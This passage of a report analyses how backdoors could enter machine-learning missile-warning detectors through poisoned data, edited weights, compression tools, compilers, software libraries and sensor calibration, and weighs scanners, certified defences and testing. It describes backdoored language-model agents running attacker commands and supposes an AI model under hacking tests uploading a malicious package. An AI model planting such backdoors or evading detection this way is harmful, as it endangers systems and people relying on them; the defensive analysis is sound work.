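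Other work covers radar images and radio signals. In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to design faint triggers for synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving radar builds up a picture of the ground. On ship and vehicle images, their triggers succeeded more often and were less visible than those of five existing attacks. The triggers were digital, so an attacker would have to alter the image files. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) reports simulations of a trigger that an attacker creates in a radio transmitter, so it is already in the signal when a receiver records it.

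The difference between digital and physical triggers matters a great deal for missile warning. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that a fixed trigger becomes far less effective when its position or appearance differs from the training examples. A satellite sees a plume from a changing angle and through varying amounts of atmosphere, and the software may reduce it to a few dozen features before a classifier scores it, so a physical trigger would have to survive all of these changes. An insider who could edit tracks after processing would avoid this problem during training, but would still need the trigger to appear in the live data.

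A second kind of sensor also limits the damage. If a backdoor hid a launch from an infrared detector, radar could still detect it, though later. Bi and colleagues recommend adding other sensors for the same reason, but point out that attackers can plant physical backdoors in those too.

### Why random tests seldom meet the trigger

Suppose that a trigger appears by chance in a fraction $p$ of inputs and that testers draw $n$ inputs at random. The probability that they meet it at least once is

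$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a trigger appears in one input per million, 100,000 tests have about a 9.5 per cent chance of including it at least once. Northrop Grumman based its results for the false-track software on a study of roughly 100,000 inputs. Testers would need about three million inputs for a 95 per cent chance, and collecting them would take 38 years at the Space Force's 6,500 tracks a month.

Testers are less likely to find a backdoor that hides missiles, because they can see it work only when the trigger appears on a real launch. If 100,000 tracks included the usual share of real launches, about 83 would be real. If the trigger appeared on one track in a million, the chance that at least one of those 83 had it would be about 1 in 12,000.

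Testers could also encounter the trigger without recognising it. One wrong answer in 100,000 looks like an ordinary mistake, particularly in software that, by its makers' own account, lets through a fifth of false tracks. Testers would have to investigate individual errors to find out that this one had an unusual cause.

Even these figures overstate how well random testing works, since they assume that the trigger turns up by chance. An attacker has good reason to pick a pattern that never occurs by chance, because an accidental activation could expose the backdoor. Then $p$ is zero and more random tests don't help. Testers do better if they deliberately build unusual inputs, such as odd brightness patterns, rare combinations of features, and recordings with parts removed. They do better still if the developers don't know what the tests will be, as in some nuclear software reviews. But there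 are far too many possible patterns to try them all.

### What TrojAI achieved

The alternative is to examine the model itself. The largest organised attempt was TrojAI, which the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in 2019 and started in 2020. Competing teams wrote scanners, programs that take a finished model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. The US standards institute, NIST, ran the scanners on models the teams had never seen. These models covered image recognition, language, simulated agents and cybersecurity, but not infrared or radar.

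Reese and colleagues report that the teams settled on two methods:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. A team computes measures such as the average, the spread and the eigenvalues of each layer, then trains a classifier on examples of clean and backdoored models. It is fast and works best on small models.
- Trigger inversion works backwards. The scanner searches for a small change that pushes many different inputs to the same answer, and treats an unusually small one as a suspected trigger. This takes much more computing but was arguably the more successful method.

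The programme's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner gives 1. For trigger inversion, Reese and colleagues list results from 17 rounds. The best listed AUC was at least 0.91 in 15 of them, including perfect results on two sets of game-playing agents and one of language models. In the other two, it was 0.86 on an image round and 0.71 on the network-traffic models. Individual teams scored as low as 0.61.

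These scores are less reassuring than they sound for someone deciding whether to approve an update. The list does not include rates of missed backdoors or wrongly flagged models, but we can estimate them under the standard assumption that a scanner's scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. A scanner with an AUC of 0.92 would then miss 37 per cent of backdoored models if its threshold were set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean ones, and 63 per cent if it were set to wrongly flag 1 per cent. With an AUC of 0.71 and 5 per cent of clean models wrongly flagged, it would miss about 80 per cent.

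Scanners also performed much better on familiar kinds of models. NIST tested scanners from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, and many that had done well in their own round did poorly, although one team's scanners became more general over time. Scanners were sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the length of training and the type of trigger. Adapting them to a new domain took significant work.

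In one of two tests, scanners had trouble detecting weak backdoors, whose triggers work only some of the time. On models that answer questions from a text, scanners did almost as well against weak backdoors as against reliable ones. On larger language models, four scanners had perfect scores against triggers that worked more than 95 per cent of the time, but results against 12 models with less reliable triggers varied widely and in the worst case were close to guessing. An attacker who needs a backdoor to work only occasionally may therefore be harder to catch, though an unreliable trigger is much less useful for hiding a whole salvo of missiles.

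Clean models also caused errors. Some had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. These shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, can behave just like a planted trigger. A warning detector trained on a few dozen real launches a year could easily learn such shortcuts, for instance by associating launches with the places where countries usually test. A scanner that flags one has found a real weakness, but the approving officer can't tell from the result whether anyone planted it.

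Engineers may be unable to remove a backdoor even after they find it. On one image test, the best listed method cut the attack success rate to about 7 per cent while keeping accuracy on clean images at 96 per cent or more. On language models, the leading entry in a late-2024 results table still left the trigger working 66 per cent of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains an unsolved problem. For a warning detector, returning to an earlier version or retraining on trusted data would be safer than trying to repair the model.

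Some of the findings favour the defender of a small, specialised model. Weight analysis works best on small models when there is a reference set of clean and backdoored models, and an organisation that trains its own detector can build such a set. TrojAI used 288 models for one image round, half of them backdoored. Training that many versions of a compact track classifier should be affordable, though the set would include only the kinds of backdoor that the organisation had thought of.

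Scanners can also compare an updated model with the one it was trained from. TrojAI's organisers found weight analysis significantly easier when every model had started from the same known one, because a scanner could examine only the changes to the weights. Reviewers get that advantage if engineers make each new warning detector by further training an approved version. Training from scratch removes it, but also avoids the damage that one bad batch can do to a model that learns continually. A developer could train one version each way and investigate any large disagreement between them.

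Theory suggests that physical triggers may be easier to find than digital ones. One TrojAI team compared the task a clean model performs with the task a backdoored model performs. In the ideal case, the two tasks differ only on inputs that carry the trigger. The more variations of the trigger that work, the more the tasks differ. A physical trigger that must work from many angles and in all weather has to tolerate variation, which leaves more for a scanner to detect.

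### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can tell the corrupted model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. The paper has two main results, which rely on different assumptions.

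The first backdoor can be added to any model, but it is hidden only from testers who submit inputs and look at the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The corrupted model checks whether the fine detail of an input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the clean model's answer. A tester who found an input on which the two models gave different answers would have forged a signature. Cryptographers believe forgery is infeasible for standard signature schemes. If they are right, testers can't feasibly find the backdoor by submitting inputs, however they choose them.

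Someone who could inspect that model's internals might notice the signature check. The second result covers testers who can see everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. It holds for a narrower group of methods, which first transform each input using randomly drawn numbers and then fit a simple classifier. The attacker draws numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can distinguish them from numbers drawn as the method prescribes. The attacker needs to control only these numbers and can otherwise follow the prescribed training method and use the prescribed data.

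The proofs assume a corrupt trainer, so they do not describe what a foreign state could do just by flying missiles. Nor do they show that ordinary neural networks can hide a backdoor from someone who inspects the weights. An attacker would also need very precise control of the input. It is easy to embed a signature in a digital file, but it would be extremely hard to embed one in a rocket plume so that it survived the trip to a satellite and the signal processing. A corrupted sensor or data link would be a more plausible way to deliver the signature.

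The theorem rules out a general promise that enough testing will find any backdoor. It also points to a practical control, which is to require the developer to use random numbers from a source it can't influence, and to record them so that others can repeat the training. The second attack depends on the developer controlling those numbers, so this requirement would block it.

### Certified defences

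Certified defences prove that an attacker who alters no more than a stated amount of training data cannot change a given answer. They do this without looking for the trigger.

The easiest kind to follow uses voting, an approach that Levine and Feizi helped develop. Engineers divide the training examples into separate groups by a fixed rule, train one model on each and take the majority answer. One poisoned example enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If $a$ models vote for the winning answer and $b$ for the other, $k$ poisoned examples cannot change the result as long as

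$$a-k > b+k.$$

Suppose a warning detector has ten years of data with 650 real launches, and engineers split them into 65 equal groups and train one model on each. If 60 models classify an event as a missile and 5 do not, up to 27 poisoned examples could not change the majority result. That would cover a state that contributed 13 misleading launches in one year, but not 130 over ten years. However, each model learns from only ten real launches, so the models together may be less accurate than one model trained on everything. Using fewer groups would improve each model but weaken the guarantee.

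Voting has an operational advantage because the detector can report the margin with every alert. An officer would then know how many corrupted examples it would take to reverse that answer, even if nobody knew the trigger. The certificate guarantees only the answer that clean training would have given, which may be wrong for a new missile.

Other methods certify a single model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tracks the range of weights that training could produce under any permitted corruption of the data. If every model in that range gives the same answer, the answer is safe. The range tends to widen during training, so such a method may fail to certify a safe model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this problem by solving for the worst case exactly, and presents itself as the first general framework to do so for standard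 training. Exact optimisation generally requires much more computation as models and datasets grow, so a small sensor classifier is a better candidate than a language model.

*RPP* (2026) certifies the detection of poisoned examples instead, so that engineers can remove them before training. It is designed for data in which some categories are much rarer than others, as missiles are in warning data. It assumes that the attacker supplies a small part of the data and has no access to training. Every guarantee against poisoned data relies on a similar assumption, so none covers someone who changes the training program or edits the weights after training to plant a backdoor.

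### What a clean result is worth

An approving officer can calculate how much a scan result should change their mind. Suppose they think there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone has planted a backdoor in an update, and they use the scanner described above, with an AUC of 0.92 and a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. If the scanner finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor falls to about 1 in 260. If it raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 11 per cent, so nearly nine in ten alarms would hold up a clean update.

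That calculation assumes the scanner can recognise the type of backdoor. If the scanner does no better than guessing on that type, a clean result leaves the estimate at 1 in 100. Adding 100,000 clean random tests would help only slightly against a one-in-a-million trigger, and not at all against a trigger that never occurs naturally. Using several scanners built on different principles would help more. In TrojAI's evaluation, combinations of scanners from different teams outperformed those from a single team, although the gains were less dependable on new models.

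The officer can be much more confident about ordinary performance. If a new detector makes no errors of some type in 100,000 independent tests, its true rate of that error is below about 3 in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound holds for as long as live data resemble the test data, but an attacker who controls a trigger can choose when they stop resembling it.

So the officer may reasonably believe that the update performs as measured on familiar data, and that known methods found no familiar kind of backdoor. The claim that it contains no backdoor at all rests mainly on the officer's initial estimate of 1 in 100. The officer made that estimate by judging who could have altered the data, the training program and the finished file, and can improve it only by controlling and recording access to them.

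## Tampered model files, conversion tools and software libraries

After training, a model passes through several programs before it runs on an operational computer. Someone who controls one of those programs, or can write to the stored model files, can corrupt a detector even if every training example is clean.

### From trained weights to a running detector

The steps below are typical of neural networks in general. None of them uses the training archive, so checking the archive reveals nothing about them.

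| Step | What it does | What someone could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | Writes the weights to a file | The weights, or code and data stored beside them |
| Compression | Stores each weight with fewer digits, to save memory and power | How the tool rounds each weight |
| Compiling | Translates the model into instructions for the target processor | The instructions, including extra ones that were never part of the model |
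| Bundling | Adds the configuration and the preprocessing code, which prepares sensor data for the model | Scaling constants, the order of features, the alarm threshold |
| Loading | Reads the bundle into memory and runs it | The loading program and the software libraries it relies on |

A change to preprocessing usually affects every input. If the code divides brightness by a constant and someone doubles the constant, every plume looks half as bright to the model. Ordinary tests would catch this if testers run the finished bundle and not just the model. Reviewers can also read preprocessing code, because its operations are written out in scripts and configuration files, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026).

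These routes may be easier than poisoning for an attacker who is already inside the network. Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that ordinary cyber attacks on the software around a model are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model itself. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. Their argument assumes the attacker has access, which is hard to get on a closed military network.

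### Files that hold more than a model

Some older model formats can store program code that runs as soon as software opens the file. Smith and Ingram write that more than 100 malicious models using this weakness turned up in early 2024 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and that others were still appearing a year later. Safer formats exist, but up-to-date software may still open old files the unsafe way to stay compatible with them. Operators of a warning detector keep earlier versions to fall back on, and if those versions are in an old format, restoring one brings the weakness back.

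Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file from malicious behaviour in the weights. Malware scanners can look for the code, but a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so there is no code for them to find.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Two attackers had uploaded malicious models to five of the repositories, and users had downloaded these models 2,428 times. Two of the five files included a hidden program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer, though the models themselves still worked.

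Part of this attack depends on language models, because the attackers activated it by changing the chat template, a small program that prepares a conversation for the model. A classifier of missile tracks has no such template. The attackers' program could stay hidden in the file because software that loads that format ignores any data after the weights. Safetensors, a stricter format, prevents this because its loader rejects files with undeclared contents. Düzgün also offers a tool that rebuilds a file from its declared contents without changing the weights. Either measure would work for a sensor model.

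Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. The scan looked for hidden data and altered templates, and a backdoor in the weights involves neither, so this rate is not an estimate of how many public models are corrupt.

### Editing a few weights

A neural network is made up of small units called neurons, each of which combines several numbers using weights and passes on the result. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that changing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a language model. They tested the method, called Lazarus, on models that act as agents, writing commands that software carries out.

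Microsoft researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in a single layer of one model. The model then wrote the attacker's command in at least 98.8 per cent of test sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the sessions without it. In a second model, editing six neurons worked 51 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent when the researchers used about a hundred times as many examples to tune the edit. The second model's pass rate on a test of agent tasks fell from 46.6 to 42.1 per cent, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

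*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's software.

In both cases the damage comes from the agent's permission to run commands. A detector that only produces a score can't download a program or steal a password, so edited weights can only make its score wrong. But a small edit can still add a conditional behaviour to a detector, as it can to many kinds of network. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists results for an earlier method in which researchers set the weights of image classifiers by hand. Its triggers worked 98.8 per cent of the time on average and reduced accuracy by 1.2 per cent.

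Edited weights are easy to detect if the defender has a trusted copy, because any change alters the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Testers can record the hash of the model they tested, and installers can check that theirs matches. If someone edited the weights before the tests, the hashes will still match, so reviewers have to examine the weights themselves. The Microsoft group had AI agents build a detector for Lazarus edits, which flagged 91.4 per cent of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of clean ones. An officer who put the chance of such an edit at 1 in 100 could lower it to about 1 in 1,000 if the detector did not flag the model, but this applies only to edits like the ones the detector was built to find.

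### Compression and rounding

Engineers often compress a model so that it runs on a small or low-power processor. The usual method, quantization, replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a fixed step $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits for each weight. Suppose the largest weight is 1.27. With 8 bits the step is 0.01, so a weight of 0.50 stays at 0.50. With 4 bits the step is about 0.18, and the same weight has to become either 0.54 or 0.36. Rounding to the nearest step gives 0.54, but a tool that chose 0.36 would still have produced a value within one step of the original. A model with a million weights offers a million such choices.

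One attack is to train a model whose backdoor stays inactive until somebody compresses it. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), triggers worked on 9 to 29 per cent of images at full precision and on 96 to 100 per cent after 4-bit compression. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes the same kind of attack, in which the victim scans a model, finds nothing and then unknowingly activates the backdoor by converting the model with an untampered tool.

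An attacker can also corrupt the tool. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, planted backdoors in clean models by controlling only which way the tool rounded. Triggers worked nearly 100 per cent of the time in most tests, and the attack reduced one image classifier's accuracy by 0.8 per cent. A preliminary test suggested that 8-bit compression leaves an attacker much less room than 4-bit, which is consistent with the example above. A reviewer can't treat unusual rounding as proof of sabotage, because some legitimate tools also choose the direction of rounding to preserve accuracy.

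Compression can also defeat backdoor scanners. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defences on two image datasets. The defences detected the backdoor in two of the ten combinations at full precision and in none after 8-bit compression, although the backdoor still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. The evidence is thin, because there were only two detections at full precision and the study used one type of backdoor, but it is a good reason to scan a model before compression as well as after.

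The simplest defence is to leave the model uncompressed. At the Space Force's reported rate of 6,500 tracks a month, a classifier on the ground would score about nine tracks an hour, which any modern computer could do at full precision. Compression makes more sense for software on a satellite, where power is scarce.

If engineers do need to compress a model, they can repeat the compression on a separate computer and compare the files. Cesarano and Monperrus note that converting a model's format typically gives identical output from identical input, whereas training does not. Compression should be repeatable too if the engineers fix the tool's version, settings and sample data. But if the tool on both computers came from the same corrupt supplier, the files will match even though both contain the backdoor.

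### The trusting-trust argument

Computer security researchers have known for half a century that a tampered tool can compromise whatever it produces. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell of the US Air Force examined Multics, an operating system that the Air Force wanted to use for classified work. They warned in *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* that someone could hide a backdoor, which they called a trap door, in the compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the machine instructions a processor runs. The compiler would then insert the backdoor into the operating system, and could also insert it into new versions of itself.

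Schell wrote in 1979 that a test team had planted a trap door in the manufacturer's master copy of Multics. The trap door took fewer than ten instructions out of about 100,000. The manufacturer could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked, and then distributed it to every Multics site.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, turned the compiler warning into a famous argument in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It relies on the fact that programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one:

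1. Someone changes the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the compiled version.
2. They change it again so that it recognises the source code of the compiler, and adds both changes to any new compiler it produces.
3. They compile this altered compiler once and then delete the changes from its source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but every compiler built from it will contain the backdoor. Reading or recompiling the source code can't reveal it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

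The argument is sound, but David A. Wheeler showed in 2005 that a defender can check a suspect compiler in practice by using a second, independent one. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always gives the same output for the same input, the final file matches its executable bit for bit. To pass the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

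### Compilers for neural networks

Compilers for neural networks are ordinary programs, so Thompson's argument applies to them directly. Clifford and colleagues cite it and demonstrate a version of it by altering TVM, a widely used compiler, to add a trigger check to any model it compiled. The backdoor worked every time and did not change accuracy. It was never in the training data or the weights, so defences that examine either one could not detect it.

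The extra instructions are difficult to find in the compiled file. When the group translated one infected language model back into readable form, the backdoor accounted for about 600 of the 12,000 lines in one function. They concluded that a reviewer would usually need precise knowledge of the attack to find it. They advise users of safety-critical models to refuse precompiled models and any compiler whose code they can't verify. They also note that a signature on a model doesn't prove that its supply chain was free of tampering.

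An untampered compiler can also activate a backdoor, because it reorders a model's calculations to make the model faster, and this changes the outputs very slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of image classifiers before and after compiling. The largest differences were below one in a million and never changed the answer on 100 random test images.

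The same researchers then trained models that amplify these tiny differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation with each of three unmodified compilers, the trigger worked 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers could also restrict the backdoor to a single combination of compiler and processor, where it worked 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with chance level on five other combinations.

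They also searched 100 popular public models for inputs whose answer changed when the model was compiled, and found some in 31 of the models. Nobody had planted these patterns, which were large and came from an automated search for images on which the model was almost undecided. The result therefore shows that the weakness is common, but not that it is easy to exploit.

Weight2Shell, which the security company CertiK disclosed in November 2026, is a similar attack on a language model. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the same weights and greeting produced a polite reply on a server with an NVIDIA A100 processor but opened the Calculator app on an Apple laptop. The outputs differed because the two machines treated extremely small numbers differently. Opening an app required an agent with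 permission to use tools, but differences in arithmetic can affect any neural network, as the experiments on image classifiers show.

A test on a developer's computer is little help in ruling out a backdoor that appears only on the operational computer. Testers should use the final compiled file on the same type of processor, with the same supporting software. Even then, random tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

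A better safeguard is to run two versions of the detector on live data, one compiled and one not, preferably on different hardware. Without a trigger, they should nearly always agree. In experiments by Chen, Peng and colleagues, the attacked models gave the same answer before and after compiling on at least 99.9 per cent of clean images. At that rate, 6,500 tracks a month would produce six or seven disagreements at most, few enough for staff to investigate each one. When a trigger appeared, the two versions would disagree if a compression tool or compiler had introduced the backdoor, but both would give the same wrong answer if poisoned data had introduced it.

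### Three software compromises

A detector also depends on libraries, packages of code that its developers did not write. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and found that it relied on 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. At 1,000 lines a day, one person would need more than 1,500 working years to read it all. A small track classifier would need far less code, since many of the 48 projects serve language models, but probably still more than its developers could review line by line.

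Attackers have already used this route against AI software. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a leading machine-learning library. Some users' computers installed the malicious package instead of the real one, and it copied user names and private files. Early in 2026, attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models, that stole passwords and access keys.

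Three better-known incidents differ in how the attackers got in and how long they went unnoticed.

| Incident | Entry point | From corrupt release to discovery | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | The company's build system | Nearly nine months | Up to 18,000 customers received the update |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A maintainer who had earned the project's trust | About five weeks | Mostly test versions of Linux |
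| Ultralytics, December 2024 | The project's automated publishing process | Less than a day | A library with about 60 million downloads in total; the number of victims is unknown |

SolarWinds sells network-management software called Orion. In 2019, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence broke into the company and altered the system that built Orion from its source code. The stored source code stayed clean, as in Thompson's argument, and SolarWinds signed the corrupt updates itself. The hackers used the access these updates gave them to go further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The Energy Department, whose National Nuclear Security Administration maintains US nuclear weapons, found the malware on its networks and said it had reached only business systems.

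XZ Utils is a data-compression package that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer and then added a backdoor that could have given remote control of many servers. Part of the backdoor was hidden in files disguised as test data, and part was in the release package but not in the public source code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by chance while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long.

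Ultralytics is the closest of the three to a warning detector because its widely used library detects objects in images. Attackers exploited a flaw in the library's automated publishing process to insert a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Users noticed quickly, but two more corrupt versions appeared a couple of days after the first.

Waiting 60 days before adopting any new release would have kept out the corrupt versions of XZ Utils and Ultralytics, but not the SolarWinds update. Waiting works only if other people install the release first and notice something wrong. A backdoor that changes a detector's answer on rare inputs would not slow down logins or overload a processor. Clifford and colleagues found that their backdoor had a negligible effect on running time. If an attacker tampered with one customer's copy of a compiler, no other users would have the tampered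 version, which is a reason to buy such tools without revealing what they will be used for.

A malicious package could also get into circulation by accident. For example, an organisation might test an AI model's hacking skills on a simulated network but leave the model connected to the internet through a configuration mistake. The model could then upload a malicious package to a real public repository. People who protect software libraries therefore have to consider accidents in other organisations' tests as well as deliberate attacks.

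### What isolation from the internet prevents

Isolating a network would have blocked much of the harm in these incidents. The SolarWinds backdoor contacted outside servers for instructions, the false PyTorch component sent stolen files to its creators, and the Ultralytics program needed a connection to earn money. Isolation also stops computers from downloading new packages automatically. Staff have to carry each update across, which gives them one place to inspect, record and hold back updates.

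A corrupted detector doesn't need a connection to its attacker, because the trigger can arrive in sensor data, which a warning system has to accept, and the result is a wrong answer inside the system. The backdoor can enter with any approved delivery, such as a retrained model, a library, a compiler or a new version of the software that runs the processor. The trap door that Schell described reached other Multics sites through an approved delivery.

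Isolation also delays security fixes and warnings that an installed package is corrupt. Developers may work on a separate network that needs regular deliveries of outside software. If only the operational computers are isolated, an attacker can still reach the ones where engineers train, compress and compile the model.

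## Compromised sensor parts, firmware and calibration

Even an isolated warning system has to accept data from its sensors. In a system with a learned detector, the current model scores these data live, and the recordings become training data for the next model. Repairing a faulty sensor ends the problem in a system with hand-written rules, but a learned detector may have adapted to the faulty readings, in which case it will stay adapted after the repair.

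The error can start in a part such as a chip, in the firmware (the built-in software that controls a device), or in the calibration table, which converts raw readings into physical measurements such as brightness. El-Khatib and Madani (2026), in *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, describe two risks for civil nuclear power plants: tampering with a sensor can mislead an AI system directly, and corrupted maintenance data could teach the next model to treat early signs of a fault as harmless. Their scenarios are hypothetical, as is the warning example below.

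### How a calibration error passes its tests

Suppose a detector uses only the brightness of each track. Clutter averages 6 units and real plumes average 10, and both follow a bell curve with a spread of 1 unit. Training sets the threshold halfway between them, at 8. A new calibration table then makes every reading 5 per cent too low.

| Stage | Sensor reading | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Missed-attack rate |
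|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | Correct | 8.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Error begins, old model still running | 5% low | 8.0 | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| New model, trained and tested on the faulty recordings | 5% low | 7.6 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Sensor corrected, new model still running | Correct | 7.6 | 5.5% | 0.8% |

The error causes extra misses even before anyone retrains the detector. Operators would be unlikely to notice them, because at about five real events a month there would be roughly two extra misses a year. They would see a welcome fall in false alarms.

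Retraining then hides the error completely. If the sensor multiplies every true brightness $x$ by $g$, training moves the threshold from 8 to $8g$, and the detector reports a track when

$$gx \geq 8g,$$

which is the same as $x \geq 8$. The new model makes exactly the decisions that the old one made with a healthy sensor. Test events from the same recordings contain the same error, so the model passes.

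Errors return when an engineer corrects the bad table, because the threshold is now too low for the true readings. At the Space Force's 6,500 tracks a month, false alarms would rise from about 150 to about 360. If the table had made readings 5 per cent too high, correcting it would raise the missed-attack rate to 5.5 per cent. In both cases the errors appear just after a legitimate repair, so staff may blame the repair and undo it.

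Someone with write access to the table could cause the same sequence deliberately. By the time the detector failed, the table would be correct again, and only a record of its earlier versions would show the change.

Going back to the previous model works in this example only after the sensor's faulty calibration table is corrected. With the faulty table in place, the old model misses more attacks than the new one. Operators therefore need to treat a model and the calibration table it was trained with as a pair, and test the new pair before changing either.

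A real detector uses many features and would not adapt so neatly, but sensor changes do disturb warning data in practice. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) note in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers routinely held conferences when moving or reconfiguring a sensor might produce unusual information.

### The failed chip of June 1980

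In June 1980, a single faulty part led to two false alerts, which US senators later investigated. The fault was accidental. Early on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, and did so again after the second false alert on 6 June.

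Investigators traced both alerts to a chip in a communications device at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The device put NORAD's analysis into messages for other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages with zeros for the number of attacking missiles, and the faulty chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says the chip cost 46 cents, but calls it only the supposed cause.

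The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, explains that the engineers' first repair, after 3 June, was to change the software so that it would recognise the error if it happened again. When the error recurred on 6 June, the software did not immediately identify it.

In 1980, officers at the command posts concluded within minutes that NORAD's data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. They had these clues because the chip failed at random and came after the computers that analysed the sensor data. A miscalibrated sensor would give every command post the same plausible error. That error would also enter the archive used for training, whereas NORAD's messages were not used to train anything at the time.

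According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD added a check that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it, and stopped using test messages that looked like attack reports. It also opened a facility for testing hardware and software changes away from the operational system. Operators of a learned detector could use such a facility to test a new calibration table with the current model before installing the table.

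### Counterfeit parts

The 1980 chip was presumably genuine. The main public evidence on counterfeit parts is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012). Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012) reported that the inquiry found 1,800 suspected cases in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. Investigators traced about 100 of the cases through the supply chain, and over 70 per cent led to China. AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) reports that the committee blamed both the Defense Department and its contractors for failing to detect, test or report bad parts.

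These figures don't give a rate, because the committee asked only some large contractors and testing companies, and did not count the genuine parts they had bought. They do show that unauthorised parts could get a long way into military equipment. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012), the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, includes a case involving an infrared sensor. Suspect transistors from a seller in Shenzhen passed through five companies, one of them an electronics recycler, before reaching the contractor Raytheon in components for a Navy helicopter's night-vision and targeting unit. Raytheon learned of the problem from the committee.

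In 2010 the Missile Defense Agency learned that mission computers for its THAAD interceptors contained suspect memory chips. If the chips had failed, the interceptor would probably have failed too. Replacing them cost $2.7 million according to the committee chairman and $3 million according to the agency. Patrick O'Reilly, then the agency's director, testified that it had found about 1,300 counterfeit parts in seven incidents since 2006, all from distributors not authorised by the original manufacturers. The agency knew of none in mission-critical hardware already in the field.

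Most counterfeiters are after money, and they take old chips from discarded electronics, print new markings on them and sell them as new. None of the incidents O'Reilly described involved a hidden function, and he called lower reliability the predominant threat. He also warned that an enemy could build a hidden function into a part and that it would be difficult to find. Such a part in a sensor could add a backdoor trigger to the data.

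Even an ordinary counterfeit chip could harm a learned detector more if it kept working than if it failed outright. An outright failure stops the data and somebody investigates, but a worn chip can keep adding slightly wrong readings to the training archive.

### Later findings

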